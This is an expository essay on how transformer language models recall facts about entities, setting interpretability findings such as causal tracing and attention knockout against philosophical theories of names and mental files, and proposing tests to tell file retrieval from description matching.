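# How language models recall facts about an entity: file retrieval or description matching

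## Transformers, descriptions and mental files

Factual recall in a language model means completing a statement about a subject with the right information. Given the words "Beats Music is owned by", a model that has learned the fact continues with "Apple". A simple fact like this has a subject (Beats Music), a relation (is owned by) and an attribute (Apple). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute, have worked out much of what happens between the prompt and the answer. It is less clear how to describe the process. It might be more like opening a standing file on Beats Music or more like searching for whatever has the properties that go with the name. Both comparisons come from a long philosophical debate about names and what they stand for.

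### From the prompt to the prediction

The Beats Music example comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, who studied two transformers, GPT-2 and GPT-J. A transformer is a neural network made of a stack of layers. It first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments; one Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out. For each token the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every token position has a running vector of its own, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. For a single position, the update at layer l is

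x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l−1) is the vector as it leaves the previous layer, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention sublayer, m(l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, and x(l) is the vector that goes on to the next layer. The starting point x(0) is the vector the model looked up for the token. Applying the rule over and over gives, after the last layer L,

x(L) = x(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

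so the final vector is a plain sum of contributions, 48 pairs of them in GPT-2 and 28 in GPT-J. (Geva and colleagues leave out bias terms and layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) The sum makes it possible to ask what any one sublayer added. It does not make the contributions independent, because each sublayer computes its output from what the earlier ones wrote.

The attention sublayer is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For a given position, each head compares a "query" vector computed there with a "key" vector computed at that position and each earlier one, while a mask excludes later positions. The head turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one, uses them to take a weighted average of another set of vectors from the same positions, and writes the result into the stream.

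In "Beats Music is owned by", the last token of the name is the first place where the whole name is available. Because of that mask, the vector at that token, the subject representation, can't carry any information from "is owned by", which comes afterwards. The vector would be exactly the same if the prompt had continued with "is headquartered in".

The MLP sublayer processes each position on its own:

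m(l) = W_F σ( W_I ( a(l) + x(l−1) ) )

The matrix W_I compares the incoming vector with a large set of patterns, one for each neuron. The nonlinear function σ determines how strongly each neuron responds, and W_F holds the vector that each neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its response. (In GPT-J the two sublayers run in parallel, so the MLP receives only x(l−1).) Many researchers therefore treat the sublayer as a memory in which the input pattern is the key and the output vector is the stored value. In the early layers, these sublayers add information about Beats Music at the last token of its name, a process called subject enrichment.

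The model has to produce the answer at "by", the last position of the prompt. There it converts x(L) into one score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For "Apple" to get the highest probability, some information about Beats Music must have moved from the name to the last position, and only attention heads could have moved it.

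### Reading and testing activations

Experimenters have access to all these vectors, but the vectors are just numbers, and finding out what they do takes some indirect methods.

Vocabulary projection, or the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring step to a vector from the middle of the network, as if it came from the last layer. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, applying it to the layer-20 vector at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The method's weakness is that models aren't trained to have their intermediate vectors read this way. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that the readouts can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) found that they systematically favour some vocabulary items until the very end of the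 network. Even an accurate readout shows only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it.

Ablation means suppressing a component and measuring what the model loses. Geva and colleagues set a(l) or m(l) to zero at the subject's last token for ten layers in a row. In a variant called attention knockout, they stop one position from attending to another. Zero is not a neutral value, and an experimenter could instead substitute an average or a value from another input. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists this among several choices that affect the result and are often left implicit. Later layers can also compensate for the damage, which *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls self-repair, so a small effect is poor evidence that the component contributed nothing.

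Patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one vector with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that vector was enough to cause the change in this context.

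Patching can create a hybrid state that the network never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, where the natural vectors for a class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both on the edge of the disc, gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. Such a vector can activate pathways that play no part in normal processing and still produce the expected answer. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) add in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one site at a time generally cannot show whether a head's effect would stay the same if an upstream head changed.

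None of these methods settles much on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires that patching restore the behaviour, that ablation destroy it, and that the effect carry over to new examples. That seems a reasonable standard for claims about factual recall too.

### Names as descriptions

People can talk about Napoleon without having met him, and philosophers have long disagreed about what connects the name to the man. John Stuart Mill held that a name stands for its bearer and carries no description with it. Dartmouth may have got its name from lying at the mouth of the Dart, but the town could keep the name if the river changed course. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held the opposite view, now called descriptivism. According to Saul Kripke's 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, they thought of a proper name as a disguised definite description, a phrase of the form "the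 x such that φx", so that the name refers to whatever fits the description.

Kripke rejected descriptivism but thought the case for it powerful. Someone asked whom they mean by "Napoleon" will answer with a description like "the emperor of the French who lost at Waterloo". Descriptivism also explains how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" could be a discovery. If both names merely stood for Venus, the sentence would mean only that Venus is Venus. But if they abbreviate "the star we see in the evening" and "the star we see in the morning", it means that these are the same star, which astronomers had to find out.

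Frege saw a difficulty in the fact that speakers may associate different descriptions with the same name. One may think of Aristotle as Plato's disciple and the teacher of Alexander, another as the teacher of Alexander who came from Stagira. Frege found this tolerable as long as both descriptions led to the same man. Later writers loosened the theory by replacing the single description with a family of descriptions. In Kripke's version of this cluster theory, roughly, each property that a speaker believes X to have is weighted by its importance. Kripke compared the properties to shareholders, some with more stock than others and some with no voting rights. If exactly one object has most of the properties by weight, "X" refers to that object. Otherwise, "X" refers to nothing. A speaker can therefore have some false beliefs about Aristotle and still refer to him, as long as he is the only one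 who has most of the properties by weight.

The cluster theory is usually attributed to John Searle's 1958 article "Proper Names", though the attribution is disputable. Searle concluded that names are logically connected with characteristics of their bearers "in a loose sort of way", and Zvolenszky (2012), in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity, and Proper Names*, argues that Searle meant descriptions that speakers presuppose when they use a name.

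Kripke distinguished between descriptions that give a name's meaning and descriptions that only fix what it refers to. He argued against the first role by pointing out that Aristotle might never have gone into teaching. The man would still have been Aristotle, so "Aristotle" cannot mean "the teacher of Alexander", and Kripke thought the same held for the whole cluster of Aristotle's famous deeds. Descriptions might still fix the referent, and the best-known argument against that view is about Kurt Gödel.

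Many people have heard only one thing about Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke asks his audience to imagine that a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and was credited with the theorem. An ordinary speaker who knows nothing of this still uses the name "Gödel". On the descriptivist account, the speaker is referring to Schmidt, because Schmidt fits the speaker's description, and "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" is trivially true. Kripke concludes instead that the speaker refers to Gödel and has a false belief about him.

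Error is a problem even for the cluster theory, because everything a person believes about someone may be false of that individual and true of somebody else, and the beliefs can still be about the first. This can happen in real cases. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms for the natural numbers, which Kripke understood to be the work of Richard Dedekind, yet "Peano" does not refer to Dedekind. The beliefs may also fit too many people, as when someone knows only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something". Or they may fit nobody, since biblical scholars can hold that Jonah existed though no one did what the Book of Jonah relates.

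A descriptivist can switch to the description "the man to whom people commonly attribute the theorem". Kripke answered with the same kind of counterexample. Suppose most people have learned to credit Dedekind with the axioms, but one speaker has not. Under the new description, that speaker's "Peano" would still refer to Dedekind.

Not everyone shares the intuition. Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich gave students stories like the Gödel case and found that those in Hong Kong were more likely than American students to give the descriptivist answer. This weakens any argument that treats the intuition as universal. But *What Kripke Should have Said* (Stanley, 2008) notes that the case is only one of Kripke's many empirical arguments against the description theory, and that the examples of Feynman and Jonah do not depend on the Schmidt story.

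Kripke replaced descriptions with a picture in which speakers pass a name to one another along a causal chain that leads back to its introduction. A description can still fix the reference at the start of a chain. If Le Verrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, he fixed the name's reference as whatever planet was disturbing the orbits of certain other planets.

### Mental files

If someone's beliefs about Gödel can all be wrong and still be about Gödel, something other than their content must make them all about him. One proposal is that they belong to the same mental file, a lasting representation of one object in which a thinker collects information about it. *Mental Files* (Murez and Recanati, 2016) distinguishes the file, the information in it, and the relations to the object that determine what the file is about.

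The idea of mental files developed gradually. In 1969 Paul Grice wrote of "dossiers", which were still collections of descriptions that the thinker presumes to be true of a single thing. In 1974 Peter Strawson pictured the mind as a machine with one card for each known item. In this picture, someone who learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus throws away two cards and makes a new one with both names and all the information. Gareth Evans, in "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973), moved the emphasis to where information comes from. He held that a body of information is about the object that is its dominant source, even when it fits something else better.

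Goodman (2024), in *Mental Files*, explains why a list of separate beliefs would not replace a mental file. Suppose a thinker believes that a was in their third-grade class and that b thought the largest number was "infinity twelve". Unless a is b, it doesn't follow that a classmate thought this. The thinker could add the belief that a is b, but the inference would then need the further assumption that the a in this belief is the a in the first, and so on without end. At some point the mind has to treat two pieces of information as being about the same thing without a further belief that they are, and it can do this by keeping them in the same file.

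John Perry (1980) used files to explain how a belief lasts over time. In his example, a teacher makes notes on a card about a student on the first day of class: first seat on the left, blonde, short, born in Ottumwa, red sweater. Later that day the teacher erases the seat and changes the sweater to "once wore a red sweater". It is still the same card, because each version developed from the one before. At the next lecture the teacher uses the remaining details to recognise the student. The teacher therefore finds the student's card by matching a description, but the card is about her because of its history. It is easy to confuse how someone finds a file with what makes the file about a particular person or thing.

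François Recanati (2012) gives the fullest version of the theory. He holds that a file's reference is determined "relationally, not satisfactionally". A file refers to the object its owner is related to, for example by seeing it or hearing about it from others, even if the file's contents fit another object better. In Kripke's story, the ordinary speaker has a file labelled "Gödel" with the entry "proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". The entry is true of Schmidt, but the file is about Gödel because he is the person the speaker has heard about.

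Psychologists have evidence for something similar in vision. Murez and Recanati report that when a yellow ball passes behind a screen and a red cup comes out at the right moment and on the right path, people see one object that has changed. The visual system apparently tracks the object by its position and movement, even when its other properties change. This may not carry over to thought about Napoleon. Goodman cites the objection that nobody has adequately tested the step from these visual "object files" to mental files in general.

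Goodman has also argued that file storage and non-descriptive reference need not go together. Some files may contain a privileged description that fixes what they are about, while their other entries can change. Goodman and Gray have also proposed "mental filing without mental files", on which the mind sorts its information by object without putting it in containers. Strawson had offered a picture of this sort alongside the cards. He described a map with a dot for each known individual and lines running from each dot to the individual's properties and to other dots. Everything the thinker believes about Caesar is in the lines that meet at his dot, which itself contains nothing.

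## How to tell file retrieval from description matching

Something in a language model must connect what it has learned about Beats Music, because the name leads to the right facts. "Entity record" is a neutral term for whatever does this. File retrieval means selecting the record by a label or address, such as a name, and then reading its contents. Description matching means selecting the record by finding what has certain properties. Both terms describe how a model gets to its information. Why that information is about Beats Music is a separate question, and it can have a different answer.

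### Finding a record and being about something

Perry's teacher found the student's card by matching a description, although the card was about her because of its history. Conversely, Le Verrier could have kept his notes on the unseen planet in a drawer marked "Neptune" and gone straight to that drawer whenever he needed them, but the notes would still have been about whatever planet was disturbing the orbits. Goodman (2016) discusses files like this in *Against the Mental-files Conception of Singular Thought*. In Murez and Recanati's summary of her view, the description in such a file also determines which new information goes into it and what counts as a mistake.

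Goodman and Gray (2024), in *Mental Filing, Continued…*, distinguish three levels of explanation for a thought about an object. The content of the thought is whatever bears on which inferences and actions are rational for the thinker. A metasemantic explanation covers what gives the thought that content, including why it refers to one object and not another. A functional explanation describes the information processing behind the thought. For example, two people with different prototypes of a bird might take different amounts of time to recognise a chicken as a bird, yet have the same reasons to draw conclusions about birds. File retrieval and description matching are functional hypotheses, so evidence for either doesn't settle what gives a thought its content.

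Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply mental files to AI systems, but their theory is about reference. They imagine a neural network, SmartCredit, whose output a bank reads as "Lucie is high risk". Her name has little effect on the computation. SmartCredit takes a large collection of information, C, and assesses how risky someone who fits all of it would be. Taken literally, its output means "Something satisfying C is high risk", and the bank adds the assumption that Lucie satisfies C. C may be too complex for anyone to check this assumption, and some of C probably isn't true of her.

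Cappelen and Dever solve this by treating C as a mental file. Following Evans, they hold that a system can refer to the object that is the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. If that object is Lucie, the output is about her, even if everything in C is false of her. The dominant source can also change. Evans imagined a youth nicknamed "Turnip" who leaves his village. Years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him, and as they learn more about the newcomer, "Turnip" gradually comes to refer to him instead. Cappelen and Dever add that an AI system's file could come to refer to something else while its contents stayed the same, because which source counts as dominant depends partly on what the system's interpreters care about.

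If they are right, two language models could have identical weights and activations and still refer to different things, and ablation and patching would not reveal the difference. They also leave open how SmartCredit finds information. C is a body of information about one applicant, but the network in their example need not look it up under her name.

### Attributes in the subject representation

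Suppose an experimenter decodes the subject representation at the end of "Beats Music" and finds "American", "streaming" and "Apple". This result fits both description matching and file retrieval, because a file on Beats Music would also contain these attributes. The model may have used them to find the record, or it may have retrieved them with the record after the name selected it. The attributes also don't show what makes the record about Beats Music, since a file can be full of descriptive information that plays no part in determining what the file is about.

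Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a set of conditions that help to show how much is missing. An internal state R carries information about a feature z if their mutual information is above zero:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) > 0

H(R) is the entropy of R, the average surprise at observing its value, and H(R | z) is the average surprise that remains once z is known. The condition that R carries information about z is easy to meet. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but someone looking for a street doesn't use that information. On Yetman's account, R represents z if it carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in that behaviour. Showing all this for "Apple" would establish that the model uses the attribute to answer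 questions about ownership, but the attribute might still have played no part in finding the record.

### Four tests

Better tests can start from what files are supposed to do. Goodman distinguishes three explanatory roles. Files let someone combine beliefs from different occasions in an inference, and keep believing something about an object while other beliefs about it change. They are also supposed to explain singular thought, which is thought about a particular object that doesn't go through a description. An experimenter can look for counterparts of the first two roles in a model. For example, one could train a model on two facts about a person in separate documents and ask a question that requires both.

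Singular thought is harder to test for because it raises the question of reference again, but it contrasts usefully with thought about whoever fits a description. Goodman cites Graeme Forbes's example of someone who believes that the official winner of the next election in Louisiana will be the candidate with the most votes. This person needn't open a file on the winner, since there is nobody in particular to keep track of. A model might likewise process "the winner of the next election" correctly without an entity record for the winner.

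Two invented cellists, Karin Holt and Elise Brandt, illustrate the tests. A model associates ten properties with each name. Nine are the same for both women, including that they are Norwegian, were born in Bergen in 1968 and studied in Vienna. Only their orchestras differ, with Holt's in Oslo and Brandt's in Helsinki. The model has also learned that Holt's first teacher was Dahl and Brandt's was Moen, but these two facts play no part in any matching. The prompt is "Karin Holt's first teacher was".

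The two accounts differ on what selects the record. In file retrieval, the name leads to Holt's record, and her ten properties are just part of its contents. In description matching, the name calls up the ten properties, and the model selects the record that fits them best. Holt's record fits all ten and Brandt's fits nine, so both accounts predict the answer "Dahl". To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter can leave the records alone and change what the name calls up, replacing Oslo with Helsinki. Brandt's record then fits all ten properties and Holt's fits nine. A model that matches descriptions should now answer "Moen", while one that retrieves files should still answer "Dahl". This test applies the Gödel and Schmidt story to how a model accesses a record instead of to what a name refers to.

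One complication is that being called "Karin Holt" is itself a property. Murez and Recanati report Aidan Gray's view that a competent speaker who finds "a is b" informative must associate some information with one name and not with the other. That information could be what the thing is called. So suppose the name is part of the description and has weight w, while each of the ten other properties has weight 1. Suppose also that the altered description fits a rival on all ten properties and fits Holt on all but d of them. Holt's record then scores w + 10 − d and the rival's scores 10, so Holt's record wins as long as w is greater than d. With Brandt as the rival, d is only 1, but an experimenter can raise it as far as 10 by choosing rivals less like Holt. If the model switches to the rival at d = 3, the name was just a heavily weighted part of a description. If it never switches, the name is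 working as a label, and calling it a property makes no practical difference.

Convergence means that different questions about an entity, and different ways of referring to it, lead to one record. If the model has a file on Holt, it should use that file to answer questions about both her birthplace and her teacher, and it should reach the file through her full name, a pronoun or a phrase like "the cellist Dahl taught". The main alternative is that the model has no record of her, only separate associations between questions and answers. Description matching also predicts convergence wherever different descriptions have the same best match, so telling it apart from file retrieval requires cases where the two accounts predict different groupings of facts. Suppose the model has also read about Holt under a stage name, and no text has connected the two names. A filing system should keep two files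 until it learns that the names belong to one person, like Strawson's machine with its cards. Description matching should start to treat the two names as one person as soon as enough properties agree. It should also tend to confuse Holt with Brandt.

Persistence means that the model reuses the same representation of a person in a biography, a concert review and a passenger list. If the model retrieves a file, part of the representation should stay the same in all three, whatever else the context adds. Description matching doesn't require a shared part, because the model might represent Holt by her orchestra in a review and by her birthplace in a biography, and either could be enough to identify her.

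*Thought coordination as concept identity*, a 2026 conference abstract about a similar disagreement over the human mind, defends the view that people think of something as the same thing again by redeploying the same concept. Unlike rival views, this one predicts that the same pattern of neural activity should recur. As evidence, the abstract cites a 2024 study by Dijksterhuis and colleagues, who found that a pronoun reactivates the same neurons in the human hippocampus as the noun it stands for. One could check whether "she" also reactivates Holt's representation in a language model.

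However, a model can easily pass this test for reasons unrelated to how it recalls facts. The attention mask stops later tokens from affecting the vector at "Holt", so the vector is the same whatever question follows. Even if the text before the name differs, the vectors should be somewhat similar because the same weights process the same tokens. Finding the same vector across different wordings, such as a name and a pronoun, would be better evidence.

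A record is independent if it remains the same record when its contents change. According to Goodman, a file can in principle lose any of its information and still be the same file about the same object. If an experimenter changes the orchestra in Holt's record to Helsinki, her ten properties become identical to Brandt's. Description matching then cannot distinguish the two records unless the name counts as part of the description. In a filing system they remain two files, and each name still leads to the right teacher. Recanati explicitly allows distinct files with the same contents.

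People with certain delusions seem to show this separation. Someone with Capgras syndrome may insist that a person who looks exactly like their spouse is someone else, and someone with Fregoli syndrome may take a stranger for a person they know, even though the two look nothing alike. Sam Wilkinson, whose account Murez and Recanati summarise, argues that both patients mismanage their files. The Capgras patient opens too many, and the Fregoli patient puts different people into one. If he is right, people can get the file wrong while perceiving the properties correctly.

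### The argument for files

The case that a model retrieves files has one premise for each test:

1. Selection: an entity's name selects its record, even when the available properties fit another record better. This is false if Holt's name stops working once enough properties point to someone else, or if attaching her properties to an unfamiliar name brings up her record.
2. Convergence: different questions and different ways of referring to the entity lead to the same record. This is false if suppressing the supposed record removes one answer and leaves the others intact, or if a fact learned under the name is unavailable through a pronoun.
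3. Persistence: the model reuses the same representation of the entity across contexts. This is false if patching the representation from a biography into a concert review disrupts answers about the same person.
4. Independence: the record survives changes to its contents. This is false if altering a few attributes makes the name lead elsewhere or spoils unrelated answers, as one would expect if the attributes themselves held the record together.

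If all four premises are true, the model finds its information about entities by file retrieval.

The argument depends mostly on selection. Convergence and persistence are evidence that the model has records, but it could still search them by description, as Perry's teacher did. Independence mainly guards against the possibility that the name works only through the contents. Apparent evidence against a premise may be an artifact of the method, because a crude intervention can damage neighbouring information and a patched vector may carry traces of its old context along with the entity. The argument could also succeed for some entities and fail for others. A model might have a record for Napoleon but have to piece together an answer about a minor cellist from the sound of her name and the surrounding text. Even where the argument succeeds, it doesn't show what the record is about.

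### Where a file would be

A transformer could hold a file on Holt in its weights or in the subject representation. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next and contain whatever the model has learned about her, even when no prompt mentions her. The model builds the subject representation each time it processes a text with her name in it, and doesn't keep it afterward.

Philosophers and psychologists make a similar distinction for beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. The belief is occurrent when it is at the front of her mind, as it may be while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath. The rest of the time it is a standing, or dispositional, belief. Some standing beliefs are easier to access than others, and different prompts trigger them differently. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial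 Intelligence* (2025), a neural network's occurrent attitudes would be in its activations. Its dispositional attitudes would presumably depend on its weights.

It's less clear that the weights contain anything like a stored belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common picture in which someone who learns a fact acquires a representation of it that may stay in memory until they need it. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, argues that if believing something requires a special relation to a mental representation of it, then there are no stored beliefs. A model's weights may likewise contain only the means of producing a representation of Holt's teacher when her name comes up, not a separate representation.

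The tests for persistence and independence differ between the weights and the subject representation. The weights stay the same between runs, so the persistence test for them is whether the same part, perhaps a particular neuron, is used whenever Holt comes up. For the subject representation, persistence can only mean that the model builds a similar vector each time. For independence, removing "Oslo" from the vector tests what happens to an active record during a single run, while changing the weights tests the store used in all later runs.

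Neither location fully matches Perry's card. Today's vector for Holt doesn't develop from yesterday's, because the model computes both from the same weights. There is some continuity within one text, where attention heads can carry information from an earlier mention to a later one. Training is closer to what Perry had in mind, because each update starts from the previous weights and may revise one fact about Holt while preserving others. If models do have files, each file is probably a standing record in the weights that the model can look up by name, together with an active copy in the residual stream that attention heads can read.

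### Filing without files

Goodman and Gray (2022), in *Mental Filing*, explain how beliefs about one object could combine in an inference without being in the same file. Suppose Smith believes that Twain is an author and that Twain is from Connecticut. Smith can conclude that some author is from Connecticut. Jones believes the same things about the same man, but thinks of him as "Twain" in one belief and as "Clemens" in the other, and so can't draw the conclusion. Goodman and Gray say that Smith's two representations are coordinated and that Jones's are not. They treat coordination as a relation between representations and don't explain it by a shared file.

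They compare coordination to a game of chess. If you describe how Smith is playing without mentioning Jones, and how Jones is playing without mentioning Smith, the two descriptions together don't establish whether they are playing each other. Similarly, nothing about either representation of Twain on its own makes the two coordinated. Even with a real filing cabinet, someone could swap the contents of the top and bottom drawers without changing what the cabinet represents, because all that matters is which cards are together.

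A transformer's MLP sublayer has the same property. Reordering its neurons, by rearranging the rows of W_I and the columns of W_F in the same way, doesn't change the output. The neuron that responds to Holt could therefore be at any position in the layer. Its effect depends on what it responds to and what it adds to the residual stream.

Goodman and Gray name two conditions for coordination. First, the thinker must be disposed to combine the two representations when doing so is useful. Second, there must be some channel of information about the object, such as watching it or hearing its name, and the thinker would combine new information from that channel with both representations. The second condition excludes a creature that sorts incoming information at random and draws conclusions from whatever ends up together, because it might sometimes be right, but only by luck.

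A language model could behave as if it met both conditions without having an entity record in any one place. It might store the facts about Holt's orchestra and her teacher in different layers and combine them only when a question required both. It might also combine new facts about her with either one. In behavioural tests, it would seem to have a file on Holt, but a search for one shared representation would fail.

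In their later paper, Goodman and Gray add that anyone who thinks files are structures in the mind should be able to point to effects of that structure. For example, if the belief that a loves b is in both the file on a and the file on b, some intervention might destroy one copy and spare the other. They complain that philosophers who posit files rarely look for such effects. Psychologists have comparable evidence for vision. In experiments that Murez and Recanati describe, a letter appears in a box and vanishes, and the box moves. People name the letter faster if it reappears in the same box, and its location can't explain the difference.

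A researcher could run this sort of experiment on a language model by changing its answer to "Beats Music is owned by" and checking whether it still lists Beats Music among the companies Apple owns. If it did, that would be some evidence that the model had separate copies of the fact. But a model that had merely learned to produce the fact in each word order separately would behave the same way.

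Clarke (2022), in *Mental Filing Systems*, and Tałasiewicz (2022), in *Files are mental particulars*, both defend files against Goodman and Gray. Clarke argues that a disposition to combine beliefs must have a cause, and that whatever causes it deserves to be called a file. Clarke defines a file by its function. It consists of an object, an open-ended collection of categories, and an association between them that leads the system to treat the categories as applying to one thing. The definition doesn't specify how a brain or a machine would implement this. By Clarke's standard, the model with its facts about Holt in different layers would have a file on her, as long as something in it caused the facts to combine. Many more systems have files under this definition, but it no longer predicts that an experimenter could find a single record that the name selects. The four premises concern files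 in the more demanding sense, and a model could satisfy Clarke's definition while failing the tests of selection and persistence.

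## Subject enrichment and attribute extraction

Researchers usually describe factual recall in three steps. Early layers enrich the subject representation, information about the relation reaches the last position of the prompt, and attention heads there extract the requested attribute. Geva and colleagues proposed this account in 2023. A year earlier, researchers had used causal tracing to find where in a GPT model the information about a subject matters most.

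### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 XL three times on each prompt. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". In the first run they saved every activation. In the second they added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model lost much of its information about what the subject was. In the third they kept the noise but restored a single vector to its value from the first run. The indirect effect (IE) of that vector is the amount of probability that comes back:

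IE = P(answer, with noise and one vector restored) − P(answer, with noise)

Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP sublayers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as they process the last token of its name. They tested this by editing the weights of a single MLP sublayer to change facts.

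Causal tracing finds vectors that help the model answer, but it doesn't show what is in them or how the answer gets from "Needle" to the end of the prompt.

### From the subject to the last position

Geva and colleagues used the same 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts for each model. They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their account covers successful recall.

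In their first experiment, attention knockout, they stopped the last position from attending to either the subject's tokens or all the other tokens, and measured the relative drop in the answer's probability. Information can still pass through neighbouring layers, so they blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. So when information about Beats Music reaches "by", the vector there already carries information about ownership. Relation information arrived before subject information, whichever the prompt mentioned first.

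In a further test, Geva and colleagues hid all but one of the subject's tokens from the prompt's last position. The prediction usually stayed the same if the visible token was the subject's last, but its probability typically fell by 50–100% if the visible token was an earlier one. This is the main reason for treating the vector at the subject's last token as the subject representation.

Geva and colleagues correct the 60% figure in an appendix. GPT models rely heavily on the first position in the input, whatever token is there, and many prompts begin with the subject. When the experimenters left the first position visible, blocking the rest of the subject caused a drop of at most 40%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation across layers 5–20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. There were still two separate peaks, so the correction changes the sizes of the effects more than the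 order of events.

### What the subject representation contains

To find out what the last position gets from the subject, Geva and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to the subject representation at each layer and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Many were clearly related to the subject. For the hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2's list included "Jr", "Sr" and "Architects" at layer 25, and by layer 35 it had "NHL", "Rangers", "Canucks" and "Oilers".

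They measured this with the attributes rate. For each subject s, they took 100 paragraphs from Wikipedia that a search algorithm ranked as most relevant and kept those that contained the subject's exact name in the text or in a title, which left between 50 and 60 on average. They split these into tokens and removed duplicates, very short tokens and common words. The result was a set A(s) of about 1,100 candidate attributes per subject. If T is the set of 50 top-scoring tokens, then

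attributes rate = 100 × |T ∩ A(s)| / |T|

The candidates make up only about 2% of the vocabulary, so 50 tokens drawn at random would contain about one. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, or about 25 out of 50. It was much lower at the first token of the name, the token after the name and the end of the prompt.

However, the attributes rate measures association. A word counts if it occurs in a paragraph that names the subject, even if the paragraph uses it to describe someone else or to deny something about the subject. Messier's list also included "Islanders" and "Leafs", two teams he never played for.

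The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, is more puzzling. At layer 40, GPT-2's top tokens included "Indonesia", "Buddhist", "Thailand", "government", "Museum", "Palace", "Bangkok" and "Jakarta". "Buddhist" doesn't fit Sukarno, who was a Muslim, and "Thailand" and "Bangkok" refer to a different country.

These words could be the contents of a file on Sukarno, since a file can contain errors. But an entry in a file would be a claim about him, such as that he was born in Surabaya. From "Bangkok" alone, we can't tell whether Sukarno was born there, visited it or had nothing to do with it. This may be a limitation of vocabulary projection, which only returns single tokens. If the vector also encodes how Sukarno is related to Bangkok, the list wouldn't show it.

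The eight words work less well as a description of Sukarno. Nobody fits all of them, and a king of Thailand would fit about as many as Sukarno does, so a model that selected records by this description alone could pick the wrong one. The vector may also contain more distinctive information that these words don't show.

The simplest reading is that they are words that tend to appear in the same kinds of text as Sukarno's name. A model can draw both facts and falsehoods from such associations. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". The association can help a model when Chicago is the right answer, but it can also lead the model to state falsely that he was born there.

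They tested whether Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model produce the two kinds of answer differently. They blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's output changed. They called a false answer an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama produced 1,406 of these and 7,381 other false answers. Corrupting the subject's vectors disrupted associated hallucinations in much the same way as correct answers, and the vectors were about equally long for both. For the other false answers, they were up to 5% shorter.

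The similarity is partly a result of the selection, because Cheang and colleagues chose the associated hallucinations by their dependence on the subject. They did not use the lengths to choose them, however. In Llama, existing methods for detecting false answers, including ones that use internal states, scored 0.48–0.69 on the associated hallucinations, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.86–0.93 on the others. A rich subject representation therefore seems to be a sign that the model has a lot of material on the subject, but a poor guide to whether its answer is true.

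### Where the enrichment comes from

Geva and colleagues found some of the attributes already present in the vectors that the model looks up for each token. The attributes rate averaged 19.3 in GPT-2 and 28.6 in GPT-J for the best token of each name, but only 4.1 and 11.5 for the average of a name's token vectors. Most of the enrichment must therefore happen in the layers.

To see which sublayers were responsible, they ablated the MLP or attention outputs at the last subject token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. The rate fell by about 88% without the early MLP outputs and by less than 30% without attention outputs.

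They also looked at individual neurons in the early layers and the tokens each one promotes. For Beats Music, one of the dominant neurons at layer 20 promotes "Apple", "iPod", "cloud" and "software". For the composer Leonard Bernstein, a neuron at layer 4 promotes "violin", "opera" and "Orchestra". For Mark Walters, an English footballer, one at layer 10 promotes "midfielder" and "striker" but also "touchdowns" and "rebounds", which belong to other sports.

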